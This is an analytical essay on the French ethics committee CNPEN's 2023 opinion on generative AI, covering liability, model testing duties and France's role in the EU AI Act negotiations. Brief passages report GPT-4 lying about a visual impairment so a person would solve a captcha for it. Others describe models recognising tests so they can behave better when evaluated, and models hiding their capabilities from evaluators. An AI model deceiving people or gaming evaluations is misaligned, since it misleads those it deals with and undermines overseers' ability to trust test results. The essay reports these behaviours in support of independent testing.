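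In the clinic case, the software firm is a manufacturer. The model company may also be liable, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the chatbot defective. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies then settle their shares. A court may reduce the amount if the patient was partly at fault. G8 does not include these rules. Under French health law, the clinic is generally liable only if it is at fault, unless it presents the chatbot as its own product.

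Proof is often the hardest part of such a claim. According to Houlié's parliamentary question from December 2025, *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*, victims will get help with this. If the patient's claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, according to HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*.

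The directive covers damage such as physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of non-professional data. According to Houlié, it excludes purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination. If the chatbot wrongly told a patient that insurance would cover an operation, the patient could not use the directive to recover the bill. Patients also could not use it to claim compensation if a biased chatbot treated them worse than others, which is the kind of harm C5 is meant to prevent.

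The companies might also argue that bad advice is information and not a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, injuring a reader. The court accepted a similar argument and held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice had nothing to do with the newspaper as a physical object. The new directive's preamble also says that information is not a product. The patient still has the better case, since the advice came from the operation of the software, but the question remains open.

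The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to Parlement européen's *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux* (2024). Older products remain under Articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the French Civil Code, as Legal 500's *France product liability* explains. But a software update that substantially changes an older product can bring it under the new rules.

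Member states have until the same day to write the directive into national law. Houlié, a member of the National Assembly, asked the justice minister when Parliament would receive a bill, and whether it would be part of a general reform of civil liability under way since 2017. By March 2026 there was a draft, which the Paris Bar examined in its *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive* (2026). If France misses the deadline, the patient could not rely on the directive directly against a private company, but French courts would have to interpret the existing code in line with it as far as they could.

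The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, such as one against the clinic. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so on 6 October, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. National law therefore still governs these claims. LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l'IA ?* describes judges working out, decision by decision, how designers and users share responsibility. This is close to the committee's case-by-case approach, and likewise leaves victims unable to tell in advance whom to sue.

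### The duties to test

Liability pays for harm that has already happened. With five other recommendations, the committee tries to catch problems earlier.

| Recommendation | Who tests | When | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, design choices | Designers of the system | During design, then in realistic use | Not specified |
| C5, known biases | Designers of the model | By the time of release | The results, on release |
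| C8, emergent behaviour | Designers of the model, "possibly" with an independent team | Before release | The results, on release |
| G2, caution in adoption | Companies and public authorities that adopt a system | Before adoption and continually afterwards | Not specified |
| G3, shared practice | A new platform and monitoring agency | During use | Results, for the whole generative AI community |

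Under C1, designers should look for ethical tensions in each technical choice, seek a research-based technical solution, and then evaluate it. The firm that built the clinic's chatbot might notice that asking about illnesses protects patients but also collects health data. It could have the chatbot ask without storing the answer, then test this with patients. C1 is less helpful when the right solution is not technical, for example when the chatbot should not recommend medicines at all.

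Under C5, designers must measure bias with standardised, freely accessible tests. The committee names no such test, but one already existed in French. In 2022 Névéol and colleagues published about 1,700 pairs of French sentences, each matching a stereotype about a disadvantaged group with the same sentence about an advantaged one. The test measures how often a model gives the stereotype the higher probability. An unbiased model would do so about half the time. The four models they tested, including CamemBERT, favoured the stereotypes in most categories.

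Open tests let anyone check a company's figures, but they end up in training data, so a model's score can improve while its bias stays the same. Keeping some questions secret would help. Sentence pairs also cannot show whether the clinic's chatbot treats chest pain as less serious in women. The clinic would have to check that itself under G2.

The AI Act contains a partial equivalent of G2. Deployers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. Fassi (2026), in *IA à haut risque*, argues that these are really duties to produce evidence, so deployers must prepare before the duties take effect. G2 covers every generative system but sets no method or minimum period.

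G3 is the vaguest of the five. The French text, CNPEN (2023), calls for an "agence de contrôle", which suggests a body with powers of inspection. The English term, "monitoring agency", could describe a body that only observes. Neither version specifies who would run it. In November 2025, co-rapporteur Chatila (2025) was still presenting G3 in Grenoble as something that needed to be built.

### Emergent behaviour and independent testers

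The committee calls a behaviour emergent if it appears in large models but not in small ones, and often surprises the designers. In C8, the committee asks designers to study such behaviour before release. In the French text, it supports the claim that emergent abilities appear only in very large models by citing a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. They argue nearly the opposite, that many sudden jumps in ability result from how researchers measure performance.

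If a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row and a model gets each one right with probability p, its chance of completing the task is p²⁰. As p rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, that chance rises from 1% to 12% to 82%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model improved steadily. Designers who measure p could therefore predict some of these jumps. C8 is still useful because users care whether the whole task succeeds, and designers don't know in advance every behaviour they should measure.

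The committee's own example shows why outside testers matter. GPT-4 claimed to have a visual impairment so that a person would solve a captcha, a test meant to keep out bots, for it. The person was deceived, although the committee says this creates only the illusion of lying. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, ran the test before GPT-4's release, and OpenAI published the episode at launch. C8 makes this kind of independent testing optional. A company that tests its own model has a financial reason not to find problems that would delay the launch. Small laboratories may be unable to afford outside testers, but the committee could have made an exception for them.

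C8 also requires designers to publish the results on the day of release. Publication lets customers compare models and makes bad results harder to hide. But a detailed account of a successful attack makes it easier for others to repeat, and designers cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Computer security researchers usually give the maker time to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Designers could likewise report at release what kinds of attack worked and how often, but withhold the prompts that worked.

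Models can often tell tests from real use, a further problem that has become clearer since 2023. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it will with patients. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but good results before release cannot replace the continual assessment in G2.

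### Article 55, the code of practice and INESIA

Article 55 of the AI Act is the nearest legal equivalent of C8. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the risk that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

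The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on about 366 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, a common estimate, its training took roughly 4 × 10²³ operations, or 4% of the threshold. Article 55 would not apply to a model of that size unless the Commission designated it, whereas C8 covers every foundation model, even CamemBERT. The threshold is crude, but it makes sense to reserve the heaviest tests for the most powerful models. However, Article 55 does not require the public bias tests of C5.

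The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. It is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, and Meta refused. The code improves on C8 in three ways:

- Companies must normally bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk. The main exceptions are for models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and for companies that search for qualified evaluators and find none.
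- The full report goes to the Commission's AI Office. Where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks, companies publish a summary without details that would weaken their safeguards.
- Evaluators must use methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving them, for instance by hiding what it can do.

The public learns less than under C8, and has to trust the AI Office to read the rest.

France set up its own institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in January 2025. It is a network of existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise steer it jointly. INESIA studies risks to national security, evaluates models and supports the authorities that apply the AI Act. It could supply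 the independent testers that C8 leaves optional, but it is not a regulator and cannot make a company submit a model. Its remit also does not include G3's platform, where a clinic could report that its chatbot had recommended the wrong painkiller so that others could learn from it.

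## High-risk status and France's position on the AI Act

In recommendation G7, CNPEN asks EU lawmakers to treat foundation models on the market and all generative AI systems as high-risk. Lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act at the time, and they did not adopt this classification. The French government, whose digital minister had requested the opinion, argued for weaker rules than CNPEN or the European Parliament wanted.

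### Three drafts of the AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, only if the provider manages risks, checks the training data, documents the system, keeps logs, provides for human oversight and makes the system accurate and secure. In the Commission's proposal of April 2021, chatbots had only minimal transparency duties and spam filters had none, according to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*.

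That proposal had no category for models with many uses. A stand-alone system was high-risk only if its intended purpose fell in one of the listed areas and the system could do serious harm.

The Council, where ministers of the member states negotiate EU laws, tried to fill the gap. One early draft left general-purpose systems outside the Act until someone gave them a regulated purpose. In May 2022 France, which held the Council's presidency, replaced this exclusion with binding duties, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). If others might use a general-purpose system for something high-risk, its provider would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, though not those on logs and human oversight. The duties covered open-source software but exempted small and medium-sized companies. A provider could also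 avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith. Because this was a compromise text, it doesn't prove that the French government itself wanted these rules.

The member states' common position of December 2022 was less strict. Under the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only after a later act specified how.

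The European Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023, sixteen days before the committee adopted its opinion. A new Article 28b set separate duties for providers of foundation models, including open-source ones. They would have to reduce foreseeable risks, examine their data for bias, document the model and register it in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also have to safeguard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The preamble states that these duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems".

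The committee's account of the drafts is mostly accurate, but it omits that sentence. It correctly reports that Parliament placed foundation models in the part of the text on high-risk systems and gave them specific obligations. G7 went further than any of the three drafts, but readers of this account could easily conclude that Parliament had already classed the models as high-risk and that the committee was agreeing. The committee also mistakenly calls the ministers' Council the "European Council", which is the summit of national leaders.

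### The reasons for G7

The committee gives no specific reasons for high-risk status in G7. In the preceding discussion, it concludes only that generative AI needs a legal framework and limits. Possible reasons appear elsewhere in the opinion. Large models behave in ways their designers did not predict, which worries the committee in sensitive applications. Developers can adapt one model to many tasks, so its maker cannot list the uses in advance. The committee also wants the law to protect fundamental rights and people's integrity.

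These points justify high-risk status only if the law should assume that some results will be dangerous when nobody can foresee how a product will behave or how people will use it. The committee comes close to this view when it cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that technology advances faster than people can foresee its consequences. But in C2 it also asks designers to keep limits on models proportionate to "proven risks". C2 and G7 are compatible if C2 is about restricting what a model writes and G7 is about testing and documenting it, though the committee does not draw that distinction.

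The French opinion (CNPEN, 2023) states that it "is necessary" to consider these models and systems high-risk ("il est nécessaire de considérer"), whereas the press release says only that CNPEN "tends to" consider them so ("tend à considérer"). The press release also moves "on the market" so that the phrase can limit both models and systems. As a result, it may not cover a chatbot that a company builds only for its own staff, which the opinion's wording does cover.

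### Risk in models and risk in uses

The obvious objection to G7 is that risk depends on how a model is used, not on the model itself. The same model can write a birthday poem, where a mistake harms nobody, or rank job applicants, where a mistake can keep someone from getting a job. Under G7, a small firm selling a poem generator would have the same duties as one selling recruitment software.

The committee could reply that a defect in a model passes to every application built on it. Suppose a model rates women's CVs slightly lower than men's, and 200 firms build recruitment tools on it. Each firm could test for the bias, but that would mean 200 tests for one fault, and most of the firms could not retrain the model. The model's maker could find the fault once and correct it for everyone. Parliament used a similar argument to justify Article 28b, noting that firms building on a model have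 no control over how it is developed.

This reply justifies duties for the model's maker, but not treating the poem generator as high-risk, which is the other half of G7. It also doesn't show that the high-risk duties suit a model. Human oversight, for instance, requires a person to watch a system at work, which isn't possible before anyone has put the model to use. Parliament's approach handles the problem of shared defects better because it gives models their own duties and keeps high-risk status for dangerous uses.

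G7 does have an advantage with general chatbots. Many people ask them about symptoms or legal disputes, whatever purpose the provider states. G7 would cover all these uses, while a test based on intended purpose can miss them.

### Open models and the licence test

The committee is "convinced" that language models benefit from openness. Outsiders can examine an open model and find its security flaws sooner, and more companies can compete. But openness also helps people who want to misuse a model. The committee compares this risk with that of biological research that can serve both medicine and weapons, and refers to recommendations by France's advisory council on biosecurity. (The English version wrongly attributes them to the CCNE.) The committee also notes that OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of disinformation, and that others reproduced its performance about six months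 later.

In G6, the committee makes open release conditional on designers' awareness of the risks, with explicit criteria for transparency and evaluation. Awareness is hard to check, and the committee doesn't propose any criteria. Under G7, a foundation model published in open access under a non-commercial licence does not count as being on the market, although its designers must still be transparent and evaluate it. The English version calls such a model "open-source", but open-source licences, as usually defined, allow commercial use. The French term "libre accès" (open access) avoids this contradiction.

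The table illustrates how the exemption would apply to three well-known models. The last column looks ahead to how the final AI Act would apply to each model if it were released today.

| Model | Licence | Exempt under G7? | Open-source exemption in the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta, February 2023) | Research only, with access on request | Probably, though access was not fully open | No |
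| BLOOM (BigScience, July 2022) | Commercial use allowed, with a list of banned uses | Apparently not | Unclear |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral AI, September 2023) | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use | Apparently not | Yes |

LLaMA comes closest to what the committee had in mind, but it also shows that a licence offers little protection. Someone leaked the model online within about a week of its release, and people who want to spread disinformation are unlikely to respect a ban on commercial use.

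BLOOM's licence forbids, among other things, using the model to give medical advice or publishing its text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Its makers thus showed the awareness required under G6, yet oddly they appear to lose the exemption because they let companies use the model. They might escape high-risk status anyway, since EU law normally treats a product as on the market only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, and BLOOM came from a research project.

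Mistral 7B is a small model with about 7 billion parameters. Under G7 it would apparently be subject to the full high-risk duties, while a much larger model under a non-commercial licence would not. A licence determines who may earn money from a model, so it is a poor measure of what the model can do. The amount of computing used in training, or the results of the tests in C8, would have been a better criterion.

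### France's position, 2023–2024

On 30 June 2023, the day the committee adopted its opinion, more than 150 executives of European companies published an open letter against the European Parliament's version of the AI Act, which they feared would damage Europe's competitiveness. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, signed it. He was by then an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral AI, a new Paris company that develops language models. In September the government set up a commission to advise it on AI. Its members included O and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, but nobody from the CNPEN.

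By late October, negotiators from Parliament and the Council were moving towards a tiered system with stricter rules for the most powerful models. In early November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for any foundation model. Later that month, Reuters reported a joint paper in which the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities, limits and testing. An EU body could check the cards. The EU would impose no sanctions at first, but could introduce them later if developers kept breaking the codes.

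The three governments argued that the risks lie in the applications of AI and not in the technology itself, which is the main objection to G7. Their point about timing was reasonable, since Parliament had acknowledged in its preamble that expertise in certifying foundation models was lacking and methods for outside audits were still being developed. But a code without sanctions gives a company little reason to publish a result that would hurt its sales, and firms that build on the model would still have no way to correct its defects.

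Press reports and campaigners attributed France's position largely to Mistral. O had warned that the Act could kill the company. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, accused Mistral of defending its business rather than the public interest. Mensch said that Mistral supported safety rules for products, but that a foundation model resembles a programming language, so the rules should apply to what people build with it. O denied any conflict of interest and said he had followed the conditions set by the authority that oversees former ministers' new jobs.

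Mistral probably influenced France's position, since its arguments and the government's were very similar. But the government also wanted a European rival to the American companies, and Germany and Italy took the same position as France. The exemption for small and medium-sized companies in France's own draft of May 2022 offered another way to protect Mistral. It would probably have covered a start-up with a few dozen employees and little revenue, without exempting Google or OpenAI.

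On 28 November, the Spanish presidency sent member states a compromise in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It described the obligations for models as "very limited" and let companies show compliance through codes of practice. Models with systemic risk would have additional duties. The presidency also asked whether governments could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. The codes resembled what the three governments had asked for, but the duties they covered were binding.

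Negotiators reached agreement on 8 December. They kept the risk levels and added separate rules for general-purpose models, according to a summary on JD Supra. Barrot promised to examine the compromise carefully and to make sure Europe could still develop its own AI. Three days after the agreement, President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, and pointed out that Britain would have no such rules for foundation models. France nevertheless joined the other member states in approving the text on 2 February 2024. The European Parliament voted for it in March, and the Council gave final approval on 21 May.

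That February, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its most powerful model without making it downloadable. This weakened the argument that France had been protecting an open and independent European alternative.

### The final rules

The Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk. Its definition, quoted in French by the think tank cep, covers models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however their makers release them. All providers must document their models and inform the companies that build on them, in addition to their duties on copyright and training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also meet the testing and security duties in Article 55. A generative system is high-risk only if its use is, so the recruitment tool is high-risk but the poem generator is not.

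The systemic-risk tier became stricter in the last days of negotiation. The presidency had proposed to presume that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, but the final threshold is 10²⁵. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used for BLOOM, its training took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the final threshold but below the one the presidency had proposed.

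France therefore got codes of practice but not self-regulation. The Act did delay by a year the fines for breaking the duties on models, which slightly resembles the period without sanctions in the joint paper.

On open models, the Act nearly reverses G7. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights doesn't have to supply the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. The duties on copyright and training content still apply, and the provider loses the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. The Commission explained in its July 2025 guidelines that a licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify. Mistral 7B would therefore qualify for the exemption, but LLaMA wouldn't. BLOOM's eligibility depends on whether its banned uses count as the narrow safety restrictions that the guidelines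 allow. The Act rewards providers for letting others study and improve a model, and its systemic-risk limit makes its exemption safer than the one in G7, which has no upper limit.

At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, France and Germany called for postponing the duties for high-risk systems by twelve months. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 postponed them by sixteen months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by twelve months for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. If lawmakers had followed recommendation G7 and classified generative AI as high-risk, the Omnibus would probably have delayed the duties for generative AI as well.

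### The evidence of influence

The committee wanted to influence the negotiations, and wrote that its opinion "proposes to contribute" to the legislative debate. The government knew of the work, since Barrot had requested it and an official from the economy ministry, to which he was attached, contributed to the text. But no document has established that the opinion influenced the government's negotiating position, and on G7 the government argued nearly the opposite less than five months later.

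Parts of the opinion resemble the government's position. The committee praised open models, warned against excessive limits and wanted legal rules that could adapt to new developments. But ministers did not need the opinion to find these arguments. Business leaders and Mistral were making similar ones, and the committee itself drew on an open letter to Parliament from LAION, a group that promotes open AI research.

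The opinion's resemblance to the final Act is also weak evidence that the opinion influenced it. The committee wanted binding duties for model makers and some transparency even for open models. The Act contains both, but so did Article 28b, which Parliament had already adopted. The opinion came late in the drafting, and its English version dates from July 2024, two months after the Council's final approval.

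Two French parliamentary reports cover the same subjects. The Assemblée nationale's report no. 2207, from February 2024, discusses bias, hallucinations and the risks of generative AI to privacy. A report by the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology, published by the Sénat in November 2024, distinguishes foundation models from AI systems, as the committee had done. Both appeared after the agreement of December 2023, so a citation in either would show that members of parliament had read the opinion, but not that it had affected France's position in the negotiations. The government's instructions to its negotiators would be better evidence, but governments rarely publish them.
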